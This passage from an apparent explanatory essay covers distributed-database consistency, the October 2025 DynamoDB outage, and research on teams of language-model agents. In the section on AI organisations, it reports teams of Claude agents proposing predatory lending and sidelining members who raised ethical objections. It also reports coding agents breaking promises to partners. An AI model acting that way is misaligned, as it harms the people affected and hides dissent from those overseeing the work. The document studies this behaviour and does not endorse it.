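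3. Nothing from London has reached Leeds, so the Leeds copy is in exactly the state it would be in if Ana had never made her change. In that case the correct answer would be 4, so Ben gets a 4.
4. Ana's change was complete before Ben asked. A single copy would have given him a 7, so the service has failed the test.

The argument doesn't depend on how the copies work, so no cleverer method can avoid the problem. During a split, each side has to refuse some requests or risk contradicting the other. Raft handles this by letting a side continue only if it has a majority of the copies. If five copies split three and two, customers who can reach the three may hardly notice, while the other two accept no changes. If they split into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority, so nobody can change anything even though all five machines work.

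Machines without clocks can't tell a lost message from a slow one. A copy that must eventually answer will therefore at some point have to do so before a message it needs has arrived. Gilbert and Lynch show that a service built from such copies can't guarantee consistency even when the network delivers every message. If the machines have timers and every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives, they can recognise a loss. They then need to give outdated answers only when messages are lost, and can catch up within a fixed time after the network recovers.

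If the copies refuse requests, they stay bound to one set of records, which preserves their cohesion but leaves some customers without an answer. They keep their independence by answering, since each can act on what it has, but they may make promises that can't all be kept. When the two agents in the corridor couldn't talk, waiting gave them better payoffs, and waiting is like refusing a request.

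Whether copies of a database should keep answering when the network between them splits depends on the consequences of inconsistent answers. If an account holds £100 and both sides of the split pay it out, the bank may never recover the extra £100. A shop that sells its last umbrella twice can apologise and give a refund, which may cost it less than closing until the network recovers.

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing services, lets customers make this choice when they store copies of a table from its DynamoDB database in several geographical Regions. According to *How DynamoDB global tables work*, DynamoDB by default confirms a change without waiting for other Regions and typically copies it to them within a second. If two Regions change the same item at the same time, the change with the later timestamp replaces the other. A purchase that updates several items may also reach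 another Region in pieces, so that someone there briefly sees the payment but not the order.

The stricter option requires exactly three Regions. DynamoDB confirms a change only after it has reached at least one other Region. It rejects a change to an item that another Region is already changing. Writing is slower, and the Regions must all belong to the same group, such as the American or the European one, so a customer can't use this option to keep copies on different continents.

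### The outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia Region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the service's address records. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which supplies a numerical address.

The addresses change often as AWS adds machines and others break, so automated processes kept the records up to date. One process, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan for where to direct traffic. Three others, called Enactors, applied the plans independently from separate locations, so that one could continue if the others failed.

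The numbers below are invented, but the order of events is the one in AWS's account:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, and starts updating the addresses one by one. It runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produces newer plans, up to plan 110. Enactor B picks up plan 110 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. Enactor B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 110.
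4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 110 with plan 100.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. The main address was using that plan, so its record is now empty.

The deletion also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. The times below are in Pacific Daylight Time:

| Time | Event |
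|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The record becomes empty and new connections fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the address records as the cause |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some of AWS's internal services |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 2:40 am | All customers can connect to DynamoDB again |
| 1:50 pm | EC2, which rents out virtual servers, fully recovers |
| 2:20 pm | The wider disruption ends |

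DynamoDB was back in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen because other services depended on it. EC2 used DynamoDB to keep in regular contact with its physical machines. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on machines it had lost contact with. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 had so many machines to reconnect that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart part of the system.

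A backlog of network updates then caused working equipment to fail automatic health checks, which took some of it out of service. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones or silence. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours and that the outage also hit Amazon's video and music streaming. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other Regions could still use those copies, although changes sent to and from Virginia arrived late.

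### The stale check and its alternatives

Enactor A had checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer. By the time it reached the main address, this was no longer true.

In a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explains that the Enactors shared a lock on each address, which only one of them could hold at a time. The lock stopped them from changing an address at the same moment, but not from changing it in the wrong order.

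Linearizable records wouldn't have prevented this either, because they don't stop an agent from acting on a check it made much earlier. Enactor A's check and its later change were separate requests, and Enactor B made its change between them. A single copy of the records could have handled all three requests in that order and given the same replies.

Enactor A would have caught the outdated plan if it had checked again immediately before each change, while holding the lock for that address. This would have added roughly one lookup per address. Raft makes a similar check possible by putting the current leadership number in every message. The clean-up could also have checked whether any address was still using a plan before deleting that plan.

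According to Howard, the designers kept the Enactors from talking to each other because every connection is another thing that can fail, and the Enactors had to work during the worst outages. The designers could have used one lock for all the addresses but decided against the added complexity. A slow Enactor holding that lock could also have delayed the other two while addresses went out of date.

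If the Enactors had needed majority agreement to act, they could have survived fewer failures. Three independent Enactors can keep working after two fail, but three that need a majority can lose only one. Requiring a majority would have reduced the risk of contradictory updates but increased the risk that no Enactor could update the addresses.

AWS switched off this automation worldwide and promised to fix the fault before turning it back on. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that five features meant to improve reliability had combined to cause the outage: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an earlier plan. After the outage, engineers built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description for finding dangerous sequences of events. They found that later changes had introduced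 the fault, so modelling only the original design wouldn't have helped.

### Copies have no goals

The copies in Raft come closer than any committee to acting as one, but the task is easier for them. Ongaro and Ousterhout assume that the same changes in the same order always produce the same result, whereas people who hear the same arguments can reach different conclusions. In normal operation, copies other than the leader make no requests of their own and store what the leader sends without evaluating whether it is a good idea.

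Agreement among a majority of the copies therefore protects the record against breakdowns, but not against mistakes in what people enter. A majority of judges can make a court more accurate, whereas five copies of a database contain no more information than one up-to-date copy. If someone enters the wrong platform, a majority will store it, and the system will return the same wrong answer everywhere.

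Raft also assumes that a faulty machine stops rather than sending false messages. Protocols that allow for false messages need more copies, typically seven instead of five to tolerate two faulty machines. People and AI agents can mislead each other on purpose, and they can have reasons to break a rule that a copy would follow. For example, a sales agent who can't reach head office may lose a commission by making a customer wait to sign, while a copy loses nothing when it can't reach a majority and stops accepting changes.

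## Teams of language models under five structures

AI agents built on language models may misread a message, ignore it or fail to do what they promised, so the effects of connecting them are harder to predict than the effects of connecting copies of a database. But they are easier to experiment on than ants or committees, because researchers can give identical agents the same task and change only how they communicate.

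In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five structures on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, so the study covers 9 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 × 2 = 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark.

### Who can talk to whom

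The structures differ in how information flows:

- *One agent* does the whole task step by step and keeps a single record of everything it has seen and done.
- *Independent agents* work at the same time without communicating. There are three of them, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- *An orchestrator* divides the task among three workers and combines their results, over up to five rounds. The workers can't talk to each other.
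- *Peers* have no leader. Three agents read each other's work over three rounds of debate and try to reach a consensus.
- *A hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange some messages directly.

A team of independent agents has no links between its members. Comparing it with linked teams shows what the links contribute, and comparing either kind of team with a single agent shows whether the task needed a team.

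### From an 81% gain to a 70% loss

In the table below, the single-agent column gives the average success rate, and the other columns give the percentage change from that rate. A gain of 80.8% on financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task (benchmark) | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
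| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | – |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Hybrid teams' results also varied widely, from a 73.1% gain on financial analysis to a 39.1% loss on planning. Averaged over all benchmarks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

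Kim and colleagues explain the extremes by how easily each task divides. When a team analyses a merger, one agent can read the news about regulators while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. An agent working alone has to do these in sequence and tends to run out of steps before it has examined any of them in depth.

In Minecraft, a player makes objects by arranging materials on a grid. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs mostly produced messages.

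On financial analysis, independent agents, which didn't communicate, improved on a single agent by 57%, about seven tenths of the orchestrated teams' gain. As in the tiger problem, only the remaining three tenths or so can be attributed to communication.

On planning, independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time and linked peers 33.2%. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, so the links recovered only part of the performance lost by dividing the task.

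### What a message leaves out

A single agent can refer back to anything in its history, but the members of a team have to compress what they learn into messages, and some of it gets lost. Suppose an agent reading a company's accounts finds that revenue rose by 8%, and sees in a footnote that half the rise came from selling a building. If it reports only the 8%, the agent forecasting next year's revenue will overestimate it, even though the team had the information to avoid the mistake.

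The agents in the corridor didn't have this problem because each could convey its whole observation in one word. When agents have long histories, a team can communicate constantly and still integrate only a fraction of what its members know.

But compression doesn't always make a team forget more. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use a fact they had already established. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for orchestrated teams. An agent can overlook something in its own long history, and an orchestrator that assembles short reports may be more likely to notice a gap.

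Communication also takes work:

| Structure | Success | Turns per task | Successes per token, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the number of tokens largely determines what a model costs to run. Hybrid teams took about six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded slightly less often.

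Kim and colleagues say they gave every structure the same computing budget, but their figures are inconsistent with this. Peers succeed about as often as one agent but have only 0.35 times as many successes per token, which implies that they used nearly three times as many tokens. The settings in the study's appendix also allow one agent 10 steps and three peers 27 (3 × 3 × 3).

Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from extra computation. The losses on planning are more convincing, because the extra computation should have helped. The extra computation also makes Kim and colleagues' explanation of those losses, that messages used up tokens the agents needed for reasoning, less likely.

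Larger teams may need disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so going from five agents to ten would roughly triple the turns. They fitted it to averages from teams of only a few agents, so it is a weak basis for predictions about teams of ten. In a separate test with up to nine agents, an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best in teams of seven, while peers running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in smaller teams.

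### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. A stronger agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the team still has to pay for its coordination. The threshold comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is roughly

0.040 − 0.236 × *b*,

where *b* is how far one agent's success lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero at *b* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Across that interval, the threshold would move from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

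The benchmark averages contradict the rule in both directions. Teams of peers gained 5.6% on office tasks, where one agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and orchestrated teams lost 19.2% on command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The rule did better for individual models on the last two benchmarks, correctly predicting whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. But each success rate there comes from only 20 tasks and could typically be off by 20 percentage points either way.

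Results from the same benchmark also tend to resemble each other, so 260 combinations provide much less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments would. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value for the 0.236 rose from 0.004 to 0.105. At that value, chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about one time in ten, too often to count as significant by the usual standard.

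They still call the saturation effect their most robust finding, because the term for one agent's success by itself remains significant. But that term is positive, and mainly shows that teams also do well on tasks that are easy for one agent. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold more cautiously, as a practical rule for choosing a structure.

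### Two ways to count errors

Kim and Liu (2026) discuss an earlier version of the study in a Google Research article, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times, and they describe this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

The full study explains that these factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. They can't mean that teams failed 17 times as often, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. For independent agents, the ratio was 63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.2.

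The factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among them when they sorted errors by type. The factor also didn't predict success by itself, though it was associated with lower success on benchmarks where a single agent did well.

Sorting the errors by type gives a better indication of whether a team holds one consistent view. Single agents contradicted themselves at rates between 12.3% and 18.7%, for instance by claiming that something was both true and false. The rate was 16.8% for independent agents, 11.5% for peers and 9.1% for orchestrated teams. Links between members can therefore make a team more consistent than a single agent, if an agent has the job of comparing what the members say.

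Adding links between agents didn't keep improving coordination. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages or conflicts over who does what, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in orchestrated teams and 3.2% in peer teams, but 12.4% in hybrid teams.

### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict each combination's success from the model's ability, the number of tools the task requires and measures of coordination. On combinations not used to fit the formula, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler formula with only ability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so measuring coordination added little.

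The full formula was better at ranking structures than at predicting success rates. It picked the best structure for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. These combinations all came from benchmarks used to fit the formula, and it did not predict success well on a benchmark left out entirely.

Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models, on web searches only:

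| Model | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The formula predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three models, with 56% success, and it was wrong each time. Its predictions were off by 7.7 percentage points on average.

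These results fit the idea that a team helps most when a single agent does poorly alone. GPT-5.2, the strongest alone, gained only three points from its best teams, while each Gemini model gained fourteen. But the Gemini models are more capable than their predecessors in the main study, so a better model doesn't necessarily gain less from a team.

### Buying more tokens

An agent can use its whole history only while that history fits in its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product for questions that need more text than one window can hold. A lead agent plans the research and sends several other agents to search at the same time, each with its own context window. The lead agent saves its plan separately because it loses part of its history if that history exceeds 200,000 tokens.

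On an internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as one agent. If those ratios held on the internal test, the team used about twice as many tokens for each unit of success.

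Anthropic doesn't say that the two sides had equal budgets. Its engineers think teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. On a public test of web research, they found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with four times its usual budget, working through the companies and keeping notes, might have closed much of the gap. It would have taken longer than the team, since it couldn't search for several things at once.

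Dividing the research well was difficult. When early lead agents gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The workers couldn't correct this themselves because they communicated only with the leader. Longer instructions, with clear boundaries between the jobs, reduced the problem. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams because its parts depend on each other more than those of research do.

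### Two programmers, two copies

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding with 652 tasks, each consisting of two features to add to a real open-source project. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code.

In the solo condition, one agent adds both features. In the paired condition, each agent receives one feature and can't see the other's. The two agents start from the same code but edit separate copies, and they can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges the copies, and the pair succeeds only if both features work.

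| Model | Solved alone | Solved as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

Pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 42% fewer tasks than a single GPT-5 agent, and the drop across all five models was 46%, even though each agent in a pair had only half the features to write.

Success also fell as the team grew. On a separate set of 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If agents failed independently and at the same rate, 68.6% for two would imply that each succeeds about 83% of the time, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that each added agent also made the others' work harder. But the sample is small, and more agents meant more features to fit together.

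Switching off the messages made almost no difference to the success rate. GPT-5's pairs succeeded about 28% of the time with or without them, although agents that could send messages spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But two agents can agree on who will edit which lines and still write incompatible code, for example because they never discussed what values a setting should take.

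Agents often received information from their partners but didn't use it. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and attributed 42% to an agent that had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. Another 32% came from broken promises, and 26% from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that adding its section to the other's copy would create a conflict. The other agent replied that it would add the complete section, and then added it.

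Part of the difficulty is that the agents work in separate copies of the code. Unlike a database copy running Raft, which can check the number on a message, a coding agent can't check its partner's claim to have added a function at line 50, because the function is in a copy it can't see. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user might be lying but hinders work with an honest partner. They suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages. Human programmers can usually look at each other's work, so the results show how badly these agents coordinate when they can only exchange messages, and they might do much better if they could see each other's code.

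More capable models may not solve this by themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a simpler game in which agents have instructions to help others and lose nothing by doing so. Across eight models, capability didn't predict how much they cooperated.

### When no member is responsible for the whole

A team can also do its task well and produce something that each member would have rejected. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams of the same model in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They used 12 tasks where profit conflicted with ethics. In ten, a consultancy advised a client in situations that resembled real cases brought by American regulators. In the other two, a team wrote software, such as a program that recommends news articles when false ones attract more views.

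Shen and colleagues scored each result on how well it served the business and how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics.

One of the largest differences was on a task about a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling it predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

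Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics, but this explains only about 22% of the gap. When Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points on a seven-point scale, down from 2.92. Playing a role in a company might also make agents behave worse. To reduce this effect, they also gave the single agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate the discussion. Language models did most of the scoring, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same gap.

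The division of labour seems to be a large part of the cause. Suppose one agent has to find the districts where loans earn the most, another has to choose the loan length that leads to the most refinancing, and a third has to plan how to satisfy regulators. Each can do its job properly without asking whether the bank should sell these loans to these people. The harm lies in the combination, so this is a case of synergy, meaning information that the members hold jointly but none holds alone. An agent that writes the whole proposal sees all the parts and is more likely to notice the harm.

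Shen and colleagues found that agents in the software teams solved their own parts, and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole program. The consultancy did have a member who saw the whole, the communication director. Some agents also noticed the problem and raised it by email, but others ignored the emails or left the senders out of later conversations. The director then received material mainly from agents who were willing to go ahead, and assembled it into the final proposal.

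The team became more cohesive by excluding the members who disagreed, and it lost what they knew. Shen and colleagues tried flat, hierarchical and other structures, with little effect on the result. Simple review by other agents didn't solve the problem either.

Genewein and colleagues suggested that a collective could consist of copies of one agent with the same goals. Every member of these teams ran the same model, yet the team proposed loans that the model refused to propose alone. The gap on the consultancy tasks was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. It was also smaller with other companies' models, though these followed Anthropic's principles less closely to begin with.

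## Ten language models guessing a hidden total

Counting messages is a poor way to measure integration, because language models can exchange many messages and still combine little of what they know. Success rates aren't much better, since a team may succeed only because it used more computation. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026; first released in October 2025 and later revised), Christoph Riedl tried to measure integration from the record of what each agent did.

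He used a game for ten agents that can't send each other messages. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden number. Otherwise, every agent is told whether the total was too high or too low, and they try again. The agents aren't shown each other's guesses or told how many others there are.

Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, had earlier given people a similar game. The groups improved with practice and reacted less strongly to feedback as the rounds went on.

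### Why identical guesses fail

Suppose the hidden number is 55 and all ten agents keep halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, then 6, and the totals of 250, 120 and 60 are too high. They then guess 3, then 4, then 5, and the totals of 30, 40 and 50 are too low. There is no whole number between 5 and 6, and if they all switch back and forth, the total alternates between 50 and 60 forever. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so a group that guesses this way can only find a hidden number that is a multiple of ten.

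To reach 55, five agents could guess 5 while the other five guess 6. They might manage this by taking stable roles, with some regularly guessing lower than others, or by luck. If each agent tossed a coin to choose between 5 and 6, the group would hit 55 about 25% of the time, and would almost certainly win within ten rounds or so. Luck works less well if the hidden number is 51, because exactly one agent then has to guess 6, and ten coin tosses produce that only 1% of the time.

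In early trials, agents did better with a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. They did worse in larger groups, where each added member cut the odds of success by 8%. If that rate held from two agents to ten, the odds would roughly halve, so an even chance of success with two agents would fall to about one in three with ten.

A single agent that could choose the total would need at most nine guesses to find any number from 0 to 500. The game therefore tests how well ten agents coordinate their guesses, and Riedl doesn't claim that ten agents do better than one.

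### Information that only the pair holds

Riedl's measure is based on *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and in general the uncertainty of an outcome *Y* is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible results and *p* is the probability of each. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is then

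*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where the last term is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*. In the tiger problem, an agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about which door hides the tiger. After it hears a signal that is right 85% of the time, 0.61 bits remain, so the signal carries 0.39 bits.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed dividing the information two sources carry into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Information is unique if only one source has it, as when one newspaper prints a match result and another leaves it out. It is redundant if both sources have it, as when both newspapers print the result. It is synergistic if a reader needs both sources to get it.

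The standard example of synergy is the *exclusive-or* of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Many staircase lights work like this, with one switch at the bottom and one at the top:

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off (0) |
| 0 | 1 | on (1) |
| 1 | 0 | on (1) |
| 1 | 1 | off (0) |

Suppose each switch is equally likely to be in either position, regardless of the other's position. Someone who sees only one switch has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the light is on, so neither switch alone carries any information about the light. Someone who sees both can be certain, so the two switches together carry one bit, all of it synergistic.

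For any two sources, the parts add up like this:

- *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁
- *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₂
- *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic

That gives three equations for four unknowns, so a researcher has to choose a rule for one of them. A common rule, which Riedl used, sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources carry individually. For example, the two tiger signals carry 0.39 bits each and 0.60 together, so the rule makes 0.39 bits redundant, none unique and 0.21 synergistic.

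### The whole minus its parts

A full decomposition for ten agents is out of reach, because the number of parts grows so quickly that even six sources are too many. Riedl therefore used a shortcut from the theory that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) set out in *Reconciling emergences*. It compares how well the group predicts its own future with how well its members predict it separately:

score = *I*(group's error now; group's error next) − Σ *I*(one agent's guess now; group's error next)

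The error is the total across all ten agents minus the hidden number. In his main analysis, Riedl sorted every quantity into two categories, high and low.

An extreme case from Rosas and colleagues shows how the score can be positive. Ten lamps switch on and off at random every second, except that an even number of lit lamps is followed by another even number with 90% probability, and an odd number by another odd number with the same probability. Someone who watches one lamp learns nothing about what comes next, but someone who checks whether the number of lit lamps is even learns 0.53 bits about whether the next number will be even. The score is therefore 0.53 − 0 = 0.53.

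Redundancy lowers the score because the subtraction counts shared information once for every member. If ten agents always guess alike, and any one guess is enough to predict whether the next error will be high or low, the group carries one bit of information and so does each member. The score is 1 − 10 = −9. The same subtraction for the tiger signals gives 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18, although the two agents gained a lot from pooling them, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy.

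A positive score can also arise without coordination. Suppose two strangers each toss a coin and put £1 in a jar if it lands heads. The jar's total has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Each toss alone gives 0.5 bits about the total, but the two together give all 1.5, half a bit more than the sum of the separate amounts. The strangers haven't coordinated, so this synergy comes entirely from adding up their contributions. Riedl's game also adds up contributions. Since the feedback on each total shapes the next round, a group might score above zero even if every agent responded to the feedback without considering the others.

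Riedl calculated a second score from pairs of agents. For each of the 45 pairs, it measures how much the two agents' current guesses together reveal about their next guesses, beyond what either guess reveals alone. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

### Three prompts

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised the agents to keep halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computers. The third prompt kept the characters and added instructions to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. These instructions directly described some of the behaviour that Riedl was looking for.

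| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole-minus-parts score above the baseline? (*p*-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |

Riedl got the baseline by shuffling the records. A smaller *p*-value is stronger evidence that the true score is above that baseline. In the second row, about 5% of groups would be significant by chance alone. All three prompts therefore gave some evidence of synergy, but the evidence was weakest when the agents thought about each other. In his summary, Riedl describes both scores as significantly elevated under the third prompt, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

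A clearer effect of the third prompt was that any three agents' guesses, taken together, predicted the group's next result much better than under either of the other prompts. But the part of this predictive information that needed all three agents was smaller than under the plain prompt. Thinking about others seems to have made the group steadier and its members better aligned, without making them depend more on each other's information.

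GPT-4.1 groups succeeded at similar rates under all three prompts. Riedl tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success. Neither did alone, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). He interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as complementary contributions. He also estimated how much the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy, but the 95% confidence interval for that effect just included zero.

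Riedl repeated the game with four other models, which won at these rates:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |

Three of the four did best with personas alone. It didn't seem to matter which characters the agents had, so perhaps it was enough that their prompts differed.

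Groups of agents running the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, usually got stuck alternating between totals that were too high and too low. Yet in at least 80% of these groups, the agents had measurably different habits. Different roles help only if the guesses add up to the right number, and these agents rarely adjusted their guesses well enough.

Qwen3 had the opposite problem and reasoned too much. Its agents noted that 8 was too low and 9 too high, considered whether the others had changed their guesses, went back over the instructions and started again. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

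### Two ways to shuffle the record

A group can appear coordinated because its members have settled into different roles, or because they adjust to what happens each round. Riedl tried to separate these two causes by scrambling the record of each game in two ways.

The first shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round. Suppose agent 3 usually guesses about 2 and agent 7 usually guesses about 9. After the shuffle, either number may belong to any agent, so no agent has a stable role. The group's total in every round stays the same, and so does the first term of the whole-minus-parts score. Any change in that score therefore comes from how well the individual agents predict the next error.

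The second shuffle cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and puts the blocks in random order, but leaves each guess with the agent that made it. Agent 3 still guesses low and agent 7 high. But a block in which the group overshot may no longer come before the block in which it corrected itself, so longer patterns of adjustment disappear.

A drop in synergy after swapping the agents shows that the group's synergy depended on stable roles, while a drop after reordering the blocks shows that it depended on the sequence of events. Riedl found that synergy among three agents exceeded the level in the reordered records more clearly than the level in the swapped ones. He takes this as a sign that the agents' identities persist over time, though it could also mean that the order of events mattered more than who made each guess.

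He has more direct evidence for roles. In many groups, some agents consistently guessed higher than others, and not just because some learned faster.

### What short games can support

The games are short, and about 23% of the GPT-4.1 groups finished before the tenth round. A ten-round game has only nine steps from one round to the next. By a standard approximation, two unrelated series of highs and lows would appear to share about 0.08 bits over nine steps by chance. The whole-minus-parts score adds this error once and subtracts it ten times, so it comes out about 0.7 bits too low. The pairwise score comes out too high.

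Riedl corrects for this by subtracting the median score of the shuffled records. A corrected score above zero therefore shows that a group scored higher than that median, but the members added together may still have predicted more than the whole. Some corrected scores are as high as 4.9, although with two categories the group's error can't give more than one bit of information about the next error. Most of a score that high must come from shuffled records that scored far below zero.

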